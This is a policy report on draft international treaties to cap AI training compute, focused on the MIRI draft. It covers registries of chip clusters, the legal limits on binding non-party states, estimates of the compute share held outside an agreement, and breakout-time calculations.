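# AI computing clusters in states outside an international AI agreement

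## What draft AI treaties say about states that stay outside

Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit how large an AI system anyone may train. No such treaty is in force. The drafts differ considerably, but the stricter ones require member states to declare their large collections of AI chips to a common technical body, admit inspectors, and forbid training runs above a certain size. A state that doesn't join has none of these obligations, even if it owns the same chips. The drafts therefore also include measures aimed at non-members, ranging from refusing to sell them chips to, in the strictest draft, military strikes.

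A state that has accepted such an agreement is a party to it, and every other state is a non-party, including any that joined and later withdrew. Most of the difficulty comes from holdouts, which are non-parties that could own or host large clusters of chips and choose to stay out.

The most specific draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. They argue that one such system anywhere would endanger everyone, so a halt must cover every country. They estimated that a pause by the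 United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint US-Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years.

### Training limits, and why the drafts check them through chips

During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside an AI model until the model performs its tasks well. The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic steps it takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2.

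The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold), a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. For runs between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must first submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the run's size, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them.

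Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a system's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict these before training, so their draft limits computation, measured in FLOP, instead. Belfield similarly observes that governments often learn what a system can do only after its developer has finished it. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability roughly threefold a year, so the same number of FLOP produces a more capable system each year. To address this, their draft bans certain research and lets a technical body change the thresholds immediately. After thirty days, a change needs the agreement of both the United States and China.

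Inspectors cannot watch every computer, but training frontier AI takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips that few companies make. NVIDIA designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Belfield finds this supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many steps in the AI chain have one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each dual-use item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that coordinates nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, says the controls are on hardware because software is difficult to monitor.

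Chips differ in speed, so the MIRI draft measures them all in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100, which performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. It is a rate, whereas FLOP count total operations. A covered chip cluster is any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or can share a job over a network. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each, in one building, exceed the threshold. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that many, though a well-funded university laboratory may.

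The choice of 16 rests largely on a division. With 8-bit numbers an H100 works about twice as fast, and a well-run job keeps it busy about half the time, so sixteen of them perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate a run reaches 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. The owner of a small unregistered cluster could thus cross the lower threshold in about a week, but would need great patience to cross the upper one. Larger clusters need proportionally less time:

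| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours |

Scher and colleagues admit that clusters below 100 chips may be quite hard to find. They set the threshold at 16 chips partly because a lower one would be harder to enforce.

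### What the registry records

Article V of the MIRI draft gives each party 120 days from entry into force to find every covered chip cluster within its jurisdiction and bring it into a declared facility. By the same deadline, the party submits a register to the Coalition Technical Body, the organisation that coordinates inspections. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and quantity of its chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where these exist, and the connections between the chips. The connections matter because training with 2025 methods needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does. Each party updates its register at least every 90 days.

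Between updates, a party that wants to transfer chips must announce it at least 14 days ahead and wait for the technical body's approval. A broken chip counts as working until the body certifies its destruction. Owners may keep their chips and continue using them for permitted work, under continuous on-site verification. The body shares everything it learns with the United States and China, which also run their own intelligence efforts.

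Other proposals have less detailed registries. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would require parties to report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware, but leaves the inspection rules to later negotiation. Belfield would first assign each state-of-the-art chip a unique identifier and record who holds it, then add random audits later.

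Article V needs to deal more fully with data centres that American or Chinese companies own in countries that have not joined. The duty covers clusters within a party's "jurisdiction", and no article settles whether such a cluster belongs on the register. The home government can order its company to file a declaration, but it cannot send inspectors into the building without the host's permission.

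### Why a non-party's clusters never enter the registry

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for an outside state without its consent. Article 35 allows a duty only if the parties intend it and the outside state accepts it expressly and in writing. For rights, Article 36 presumes that the state assents unless it indicates otherwise. The parties to an AI agreement can therefore offer an outside state access to their chips without its signature, but they cannot require it to count its own chips or register its clusters, whatever their size, without its consent.

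Governments sometimes accept a treaty's terms without joining it. Taiwan is not a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) but has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest the same approach for an AI agreement, which would need Taiwan's cooperation because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. Its disputed status makes it harder for Taiwan to sign as an ordinary party.

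Under the consent rule, parties can still agree on how they themselves will treat outsiders. For example, they can promise each other not to sell chips to non-parties without needing any outsider's consent. Article I of the MIRI draft is worded more broadly. It reserves to parties the right to own or operate chips and factories that could lead to ASI if unsupervised. This can legally commit parties to withhold such chips and factories from non-parties, but a non-party that builds its own chips has broken no commitment. MIRI also interprets the article narrowly in the May 2026 text, saying that signatories need not enforce the prohibition on outsiders and owe each other only a duty to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to that end.

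The draft's Protective Actions extend to military strikes on non-parties, and parties agree in advance not to treat a proper strike as aggression. A non-party has not agreed to this, so whether a strike on its territory was lawful would depend on the UN Charter. The UN Security Council can also bind a state that rejects a treaty, as it did when it imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after that country had announced its withdrawal from the NPT. But each of the five permanent members can veto such a resolution, so this route would not work against a permanent member that stayed outside the agreement, and it might not work against states friendly with one.

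### The drafts compared

The proposals disagree most about which states must act first. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China must do so. They form the Executive Council, and each can veto decisions of the technical body. Other states join later, and Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to do so because of the two countries' influence and lead in AI.

A later draft for middle powers assumes the opposite, that neither superpower will begin. It would take effect once its signatories made up at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. They would then jointly pressure every state outside the agreement, including the superpowers. The draft is designed to work with a verification system such as the one in Articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft.

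Belfield's scheme would let companies keep training the largest models, under national rules that apply from 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold. An International AI Agency would check those rules, and a Secure Chips Agreement would let only states with certified rules import state-of-the-art chips. The United States and its allies are the natural founders because the agreement would build on existing American chip export controls.

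Two proposals from 2023 are mainly of historical interest. Like MIRI's treaty, the Miotti and Wasil treaty bans systems above 10^24 FLOP, but it counts operations on 32-bit numbers, so the two limits differ slightly. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation for civilian AI that would certify whole jurisdictions, similar to the international audits of aviation authorities. States could then refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified jurisdictions and withhold specialised hardware from them.

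| Proposal | Who must join first | Chip exports to outsiders | Other trade | Inducements | Force | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | United States and China | Presumption of denial: no sale unless a special case exists | Sanctions as a step before force | Only parties may have chips and chip factories, under supervision | Last resort, against parties and non-parties | 12 months' notice; the state gives up its covered clusters |
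| Middle-power agreement | States with 20% of world GDP and 20% of population | Controls on AI hardware and software | Import limits on AI services; at the extreme, full economic isolation | Members escape these measures | Self-defence claims in extreme cases | First version lacks an answer to superpower pressure on members to leave |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | United States and allies | No advanced chips without certified national rules | Chip access is the main lever | Access to chips | No military provision | A state without certified rules loses chip imports |
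| Compute-cap treaty (*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*) | Any two states | No rule | No rule | Worldwide benefit-sharing, for members and others alike | No rule; parties report suspected projects to the UN Security Council | 6 months' notice |
| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | States ready to close their markets | Optional controls on specialised hardware | Import bans on goods that depend on uncertified AI | Market access | No military provision | A state without certification loses market access |

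The compute-cap treaty has almost no provisions for dealing with states that stay outside it. It would enter into force after two ratifications, even if neither state had a large data centre. Its benefit-sharing clause gives outside states no reason to join, because the benefits go to everyone.

The MIRI draft is far fuller, but its articles leave out some of what its drafters intend for outsiders. In a November 2025 reply to the objection that holdouts would defeat the agreement, MIRI recommends import bans on AI services from non-parties, access to the coalition's computing clusters for states that join, and technical help and cost-sharing for poorer ones. The treaty text requires none of these. Its articles offer a government that joins little beyond a right to keep its chips under supervision. None of the fifteen articles deals specifically with accession or with the number of ratifications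 needed for the agreement to enter into force.

A harder gap in the draft concerns chips that are already in a non-party state when the agreement starts. The export rules stop only new deliveries, and Protective Actions require credible evidence that someone is working toward ASI or is about to. The draft has no procedure for the ordinary case of a country with a few thousand chips and no known plans for them. It includes no purchase programme for non-parties and no standing offer of inspection without membership. The November 2025 reply relies on chips wearing out and becoming obsolete over time.

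Refusing to sell chips has less effect on a state that can make its own, which is a weakness of both Belfield's scheme and the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China already makes some notable AI chips, and they deal with this by making China a founder. A US-led chip agreement without China would have the least effect on the state most likely to stay outside it.

Some recent proposals are not draft treaties. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called for a deal among all major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's researchers, says the recommendation is worth making even if its audience will probably not listen.

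### How far governments have got

The United States and China have begun to talk about narrower subjects. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which is to meet next by November. The dialogue's name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese State Council's version of the announcement uses "AI" instead.

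Some commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

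In November 2026, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this will work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Meanwhile, Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies.

Neither the September announcement nor the Shenzhen understanding limits the computing power that either country may use for training or calls for anyone to declare a cluster. Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path to their agreement. The first stage includes joint declarations on banned uses. The second includes secure channels between officials and annual confidential disclosures of the location and capacity of each side's data centres. Talks on a training limit and chip registration start only in the third.

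## How much AI computing power would lie outside an agreement

If the United States, China and their close partners all joined an agreement, roughly 6 percent of the world's AI computing power would be in states outside it. If China stayed out, the figure would be about 16 percent. If only middle powers joined, it would be close to 90 percent. These estimates are rough. The 6 percent could easily be 3 or 9, because it depends on a guess about which countries with smaller shares would join.

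### What the datasets count and what they miss

Most published figures go back to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps several public datasets on AI hardware. Pilz and colleagues (2025) compiled more than 500 systems for its dataset of individual clusters and, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found about 75 percent of the recorded performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. Those shares are now mainly of historical interest, and they described only the systems the researchers had recorded. According to Epoch's documentation, as quoted in Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI*, the dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance.

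Low coverage distorts the shares if it varies between countries, as it probably does. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because information on China's computing infrastructure is limited. If the researchers had recorded 20 percent of American capacity and only 10 percent of Chinese capacity, the true ratio between the two countries would be 2.5 to 1, rather than the recorded 5 to 1. Coverage would be worst for a holdout that wanted to hide its clusters.

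Another Epoch dataset covers very large data centres. In July 2026 it listed more than 60 sites, operating or under construction, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that three of the top 60 were in China. Such a list is useful for tracking giant campuses, but it would miss a country with twenty medium-sized clusters.

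Counting chips as they are sold gives much better coverage. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates deliveries of chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together make up the large majority of the world's AI capacity. The estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. They omit smaller designers, and chips may not be installed until some time after delivery. The larger problem for a treaty is that sales data don't show which country each chip went to.

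Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who bought the chips, based on company disclosures and outside analysts' estimates. It covers the largest American cloud companies, the AI developer xAI, and Chinese customers as a group. It does not list owners in the Gulf, India or Brazil separately, so the states most likely to stay outside a broad agreement are combined in a remainder with no breakdown.

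The best and newest source for the purposes of an agreement is Epoch AI's October 2026 estimates of where AI chips end up, country by country, which draw mainly on customs records. Customs records capture most advanced AI chips because companies package almost all of them in Taiwan, so most cross a border on their way to a data centre. The records are sometimes wrong, however. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes as consistent with smuggling.

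### Country shares and the size of the world stock

By these customs-based estimates, 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries combined. The American lead is growing. The United States took 78 percent of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

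The same report puts China's share of the world's AI chips at 18 percent by number. This is nearly double its share in H100-equivalents, because China relies more on slower chips. A registry that recorded only how many chips each party had would therefore considerably overstate China's capacity.

Other recent figures for China's share fall between 10 and 15 percent. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power*, a bank's summary from February 2026, gives the United States 75 percent, China 15 percent, the European Union less than 5 percent and everyone else 5 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at around 11 percent, measured by the electric power its chips draw.

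Much of the uncertainty about China's share of the world's AI computing power comes from smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. With the low smuggling estimate the total would be 1.6 million, and with the high one 2.9 million. The world stock is 17 to 20 million, so China's share could be anywhere from 8 to 17 percent.

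Chips in transit also complicate the count. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the stockpile equals about 600,000 H100s, or about 30 percent of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Anyone compiling the figures has to decide whether to count chips in Hong Kong warehouses as Chinese capacity, and whether to count idle chips at all.

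Estimates of the world stock vary more than the shares do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI put the stock at about 20 million in May 2026. Liang's article implies a total of about 44 million, since it counts the 12 million H100-equivalents at the largest sites as 27 percent of the world's deployed capacity. The 12 million include unfinished sites, which may explain part of the gap.

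The stock is also growing. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. At that rate, the stock would grow from 20 million in May 2026 to about 35 million in December. Thirty-five million is a reasonable working figure, with 20 million and 44 million as outer limits.

### Where chips stand, who owns them and whose laws reach the owner

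All the country shares above are based on where chips are located. A government may care just as much about who owns them, and ownership can differ widely from location. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) finds such differences throughout the AI industry. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the supply chain positions it tracks, but only one of these activities takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. The report stresses that neither a company's headquarters nor an activity's location alone gives a government control.

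Consider an American cloud company that owns 100,000 H100-equivalents in the United Arab Emirates. The United States has joined an agreement and the Emirates have not. (The cluster is invented, but the arrangement is an ordinary one.)

The cluster is outside the agreement by location but inside it by ownership. The Emirati government could seize the machines, while Washington can order the company to declare the cluster, report what customers do with the chips, and refuse certain jobs. A similar US order in June 2026 directed Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts.

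The company is subject to the laws of both countries. The United States can require it to disclose how customers use the chips, and the Emirates can forbid the disclosure. If the Emirates seized the cluster, it would immediately count as outside the agreement by ownership, while the count by location would stay the same. If the agreement had relied on the company's cooperation, 100,000 chips would then be unsupervised, enough to reach the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold in under three hours.

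If an Emirati company had bought the same chips, the cluster would be outside the agreement by both location and ownership. The United States would still have some influence, because the chips are American designs and the owner would want replacements, software and the next generation of chips. Japan is in a similar position. Its Noetra project plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips for a group of Japanese companies, and Brookings still considers it exposed to American jurisdiction.

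Some clusters are easy to classify. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is in China, belongs to a Chinese company and uses Huawei's own Ascend chips. It has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

The United States has a larger share of the world's AI computing power by ownership than by location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That nearly matches the share located in the United States, even without counting xAI and the smaller American cloud companies, so American companies probably own a good deal of capacity abroad. China holds about 10 percent, which leaves less than a fifth for all other owners, including xAI and the smaller American cloud companies.

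American authority extends further still, because nearly every AI chip outside China comes from a company subject to American law. Of the five chip designers that Epoch tracks, only Huawei is not American, and Epoch expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But American influence is strongest before chips are delivered, since export rules stop only new shipments.

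These counts don't show who uses the chips. Most frontier AI developers don't own the chips they train on, and Epoch tracks users separately in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A developer from a state outside the agreement can rent a cluster in a member state and use it remotely. The registry would list that cluster, but the results would belong to the outside developer.

A registry backed by inspections should count clusters by location, because the host government decides whether inspectors get in. Counting by ownership better shows how many of the outside clusters members could still learn about through their own companies. Negotiators need to keep the two counts separate, because adding American-owned chips to chips located in the Gulf would count the hypothetical cluster above twice.

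The choice matters far more for the total outside an agreement than for the world total. The 100,000 chips in the example are 0.3 percent of a world stock of 35 million, but about 5 percent of the chips that would lie outside the broadest agreement.

### Three possible memberships

The share of AI computing power outside an agreement is 100 percent minus the members' shares. The United States, with 72 percent, and China, with 10 percent, are easy to account for in this calculation. The other 18 percent is harder. Europe has about 5 percentage points of it, and the remaining 13 are split among Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada, Australia, India, the Gulf states, Southeast Asia and all other countries.

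Diplomatic groupings are only a limited guide to which states would join an agreement. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. China launched a rival group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2026 with 29 founding members, and Kazakhstan has joined both.

A rough assumption is that close partners of the United States hold two-thirds of the 18 points, or 12, with limits of 9 and 15. A negotiator could replace this guess with the individual country figures in Epoch's customs data. The ranges in the table also use 8 to 17 percent for China and 20 to 44 million H100-equivalents for the world stock. They combine the extremes of each input, so the true values probably lie well inside them. For middle powers, the range runs from an agreement that only European states join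 to one that includes every country except the two superpowers.

| Members | Share outside | H100-equivalents outside | Largest likely holdouts | Share outside in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, China and close partners | 6% (3–9%) | 2.1 million (0.6–4 million) | Gulf states, India, Malaysia | 5% |
| United States and allies, without China | 16% (11–26%) | 5.6 million (2.2–11 million) | China | 20% |
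| Middle powers, without either superpower | 88% (82–95%) | 31 million (16–42 million) | United States, then China | 89% |

The last column uses the shares that Europe 2031 assumes for 2031: 15 percent for China, 5 percent for Europe and 11 percent for all other countries except the United States. The column again assigns two-thirds of the non-superpower total to close partners.

If both superpowers joined, the computing power outside the agreement would be small but divided among many governments, none of which would hold most of it. American companies would own some of the chips, so members could learn about them through the owners. A few construction projects could also change the total substantially. Europe 2031 lists very large data centres planned in the rest of the world with a combined power of almost 24 gigawatts, more than the 21 gigawatts it projects for all of Europe in 2031.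 If Europe's 21 gigawatts are 5 percent of the world total, those projects come to nearly 6 percent. If most of them were finished in states that stayed outside the agreement, the 5 percent in the table would be too low.

If China stays out of the agreement, the outside stock is less than three times as large as if it joins, but the total understates the change. China alone would hold about 3.5 million H100-equivalents under one government that could move, combine or hide them, while the 2.1 million in other non-party states have no common owner. China is also the only holdout that makes AI chips in quantity, so its stock would continue to grow under an export ban, though slowly. Of the three memberships, only the one without China has a 2031 forecast that is clearly worse than today's figure.

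An agreement among middle powers alone would register about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, or roughly 4 million H100-equivalents. Nearly all frontier training takes place in the two countries that would be the largest holdouts. The members' share would be smaller if counted by ownership, since American cloud companies own some of the clusters on their territory. The United States could also put pressure on the rest. Brookings expects that even a modest joint effort by middle powers might lead the United States to attach licence conditions to advanced chips or tighten the terms of cloud contracts. Such a registry could show that its members were keeping their promises, but it would cover very little of the computing power that a limit is meant to restrain.

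### How the shares change as the world builds more chips

A fixed stock of chips quickly becomes a small part of the total. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips appear in the sales figures.

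You's finding covers only new chips, while a treaty has to deal with all existing chips. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate, and the 2.6-fold growth that Li measured is consistent with this. Emberson's older estimate, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, was that the stock grew 3.3-fold a year, but that was an average since 2022 and so included the surge of 2023.

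Suppose that the two superpowers and their partners join, and that an export ban then stops all deliveries to non-party states. The outside stock stays at 2.1 million H100-equivalents. If members keep building at 2.5-fold a year, the outside share falls from 6 percent to 0.4 percent in three years. But members may not keep building, because a limit on training removes one of the main reasons to buy chips. If members stop and the export ban fails, the outcome is very different:

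| Years after the agreement starts | Members grow 2.5-fold a year, outsiders stand still | Both stand still | Members stand still, outsiders grow 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 6% | 14% |
| 2 | 1% | 6% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 6% | 50% |

The last column assumes worst-case growth among the outsiders, from 2.1 million to about 33 million H100-equivalents. No group of holdouts could buy that many if the main chipmakers were enforcing a ban. The column does show that a strict agreement can tolerate less leakage than a loose one, because when the members' own stock stops growing, leaked chips make up a larger share of the total.

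Even in the favourable case, all 2.1 million chips remain after three years and can do as much arithmetic as before. Whether a holdout can exceed the MIRI draft's limits depends on how many chips it has and how long it runs them, not on its share of the world total. The share matters when judging, for example, whether a holdout could compete commercially or catch up with members that were still training larger models.

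Ageing only slowly reduces the computing power outside an agreement. Epoch AI found that an Nvidia generation tends to make up less than half of Nvidia's cumulative computing power about four years after its introduction. Its share falls because newer chips are faster and more numerous, but the older chips still run at their original speed. They use more electricity per calculation than new chips, though the extra cost would matter much less to a government determined to train a model than to a company.

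Physical failures reduce capacity. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, 2.1 million would fall to about 1.5 million after three years and 0.7 million after ten. The owner could slow this decline by running the chips less hard and taking parts from broken machines. Failures hardly affect the estimates for the world as a whole, because the stock grows 2.5-fold each year, so only about 6 percent of it is more than three years old. In a state cut off from new deliveries, every chip would be at least that old after three years.

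MIRI's argument that existing chips will wear out is therefore weaker than it sounds. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, the pace Scher and colleagues assume, a stock that loses a tenth of its chips annually would still become about 2.7 times as useful each year. Waiting for the chips to fail works only if the agreement also slows research on training methods, or at least keeps the results from reaching the holdout.

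## Whether a registry of members' clusters can support a limit

A limit on training works against a state outside the agreement if no unregistered cluster can finish a prohibited run before other states detect and stop it. The registry helps only indirectly. Members can use it to check one another, and their intelligence services can use it to see which large clusters they don't need to investigate, but it doesn't slow a run in a country that declares nothing. Whether the limit works depends on how many chips that country can bring together, how large the prohibited run is, and how long other states need to react.

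### How long a prohibited run takes

Dividing the size of a run by the speed of the cluster gives the time it takes:

t = C / (N × r)

Here C is the training size in FLOP, N is the number of H100-equivalents, and r is the number of useful operations each performs per second. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips busy half the time, which makes r about 10^15. A thousand chips then perform 10^18 operations a second, so a run at the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP takes a million seconds, or about 12 days.

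The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the Strict Threshold. Newer runs are probably larger, but developers seldom disclose their size, so the table also covers a run ten times as large.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 990 years | 9,900 years |
| 100 | 3.8 months | 160 years | 1,600 years |
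| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years | 160 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 19 months | 16 years |
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | 58 days | 19 months |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 6 days | 58 days |

Real runs would usually take longer. Training with 16-bit numbers doubles the time, and a developer normally needs trial runs before the main one. The smallest clusters also lack the memory to train the largest models.

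The formula assumes that all N chips can work on one job. The 2.1 million H100-equivalents that might lie outside even the broadest agreement could together finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in under three days, but they belong to many owners in many countries. The relevant N is therefore the largest group of chips that one holdout can link together. Better ways of training across distant sites would make that group larger, which is why the MIRI draft restricts research on them.

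### Breakout time and the largest cluster members can tolerate

Breakout time is how long a state would take to reach the prohibited capability after deciding to break or ignore the limit. It includes the computing time and any time the state needs to gather chips, data and engineers. A holdout that already runs a data centre for other purposes could skip most of this preparation, so cautious members would assume that breakout takes only the computing time.

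If members need a time T to notice a run and stop it, the same formula gives the largest unregistered cluster they can tolerate, N = C / (r × T):

| Time members need to notice and stop a run | Largest tolerable cluster, limit of 10^24 FLOP | Largest tolerable cluster, limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 390 | 190,000 |
| 6 months | 63 | 32,000 |
| 1 year | 32 | 16,000 |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find clusters of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect difficulty with those below 100. If they are right, members that need six months to act could enforce a limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOP against a holdout, because any cluster that could reach the limit in that time would be large enough to find. The same members could not enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which 100 hidden chips would pass in under four months.

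Members could not find an unregistered cluster of a thousand H100-equivalents by subtracting the number of registered chips from the number ever made. Estimates of the world stock run from 20 to 44 million H100-equivalents, so the uncertainty is far larger than the cluster.

The MIRI draft's low limit is still defensible, because a single run above it is unlikely to cause a disaster. Scher and colleagues set it below the level at which they expect AI to become dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took three times as much computation as the limit allows. A low limit gives members time to respond between a holdout's first large run and a dangerous one. Nobody can say how much time, because nobody knows what size of run would produce a dangerous system.

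### How better training methods erode a limit

A limit stated in FLOP will take as long to reach in three years as it does today. What changes is how capable the resulting model is. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor g every year, then after n years the time to reach that ability is

t = C / (N × r × g^n)

With g = 3, the computation needed falls 27-fold in three years. A cluster of 1,000 chips would now take 16 years to match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but would then take about seven months. If members needed six months to react, the largest cluster they could tolerate would shrink from 32,000 chips to about 1,200, close to the size at which Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could find a cluster.

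The technical body could lower the FLOP thresholds to keep pace, but it would also have to lower the registration threshold, from sixteen H100-equivalents to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, which is one of their reasons for restricting research on training methods.

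The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. The computation needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, which means it fell 2.8-fold a year. The halving time has a wide 95 percent confidence interval, roughly 5 to 14 months. Later estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists one estimate of about threefold a year and another of about fourfold, which is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year by comparing models from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

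A holdout may progress faster than these averages while it is behind, because it can copy what others have already worked out. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that this catch-up progress cuts the computation needed to reach a given level of ability 16- to 60-fold a year. For each level, the analysis fits a line over time through the models that reached it with the least computation so far. The estimate may be partly inflated, because a model that learned from the outputs of one trained with more computation looks more efficient than it is, but a holdout could train its models the same way.

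Small clusters, however, may gain less than average from algorithmic progress. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the past decade's efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run. Most of the innovations tested gave small gains that were the same at every size and together came to less than tenfold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new model design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP.

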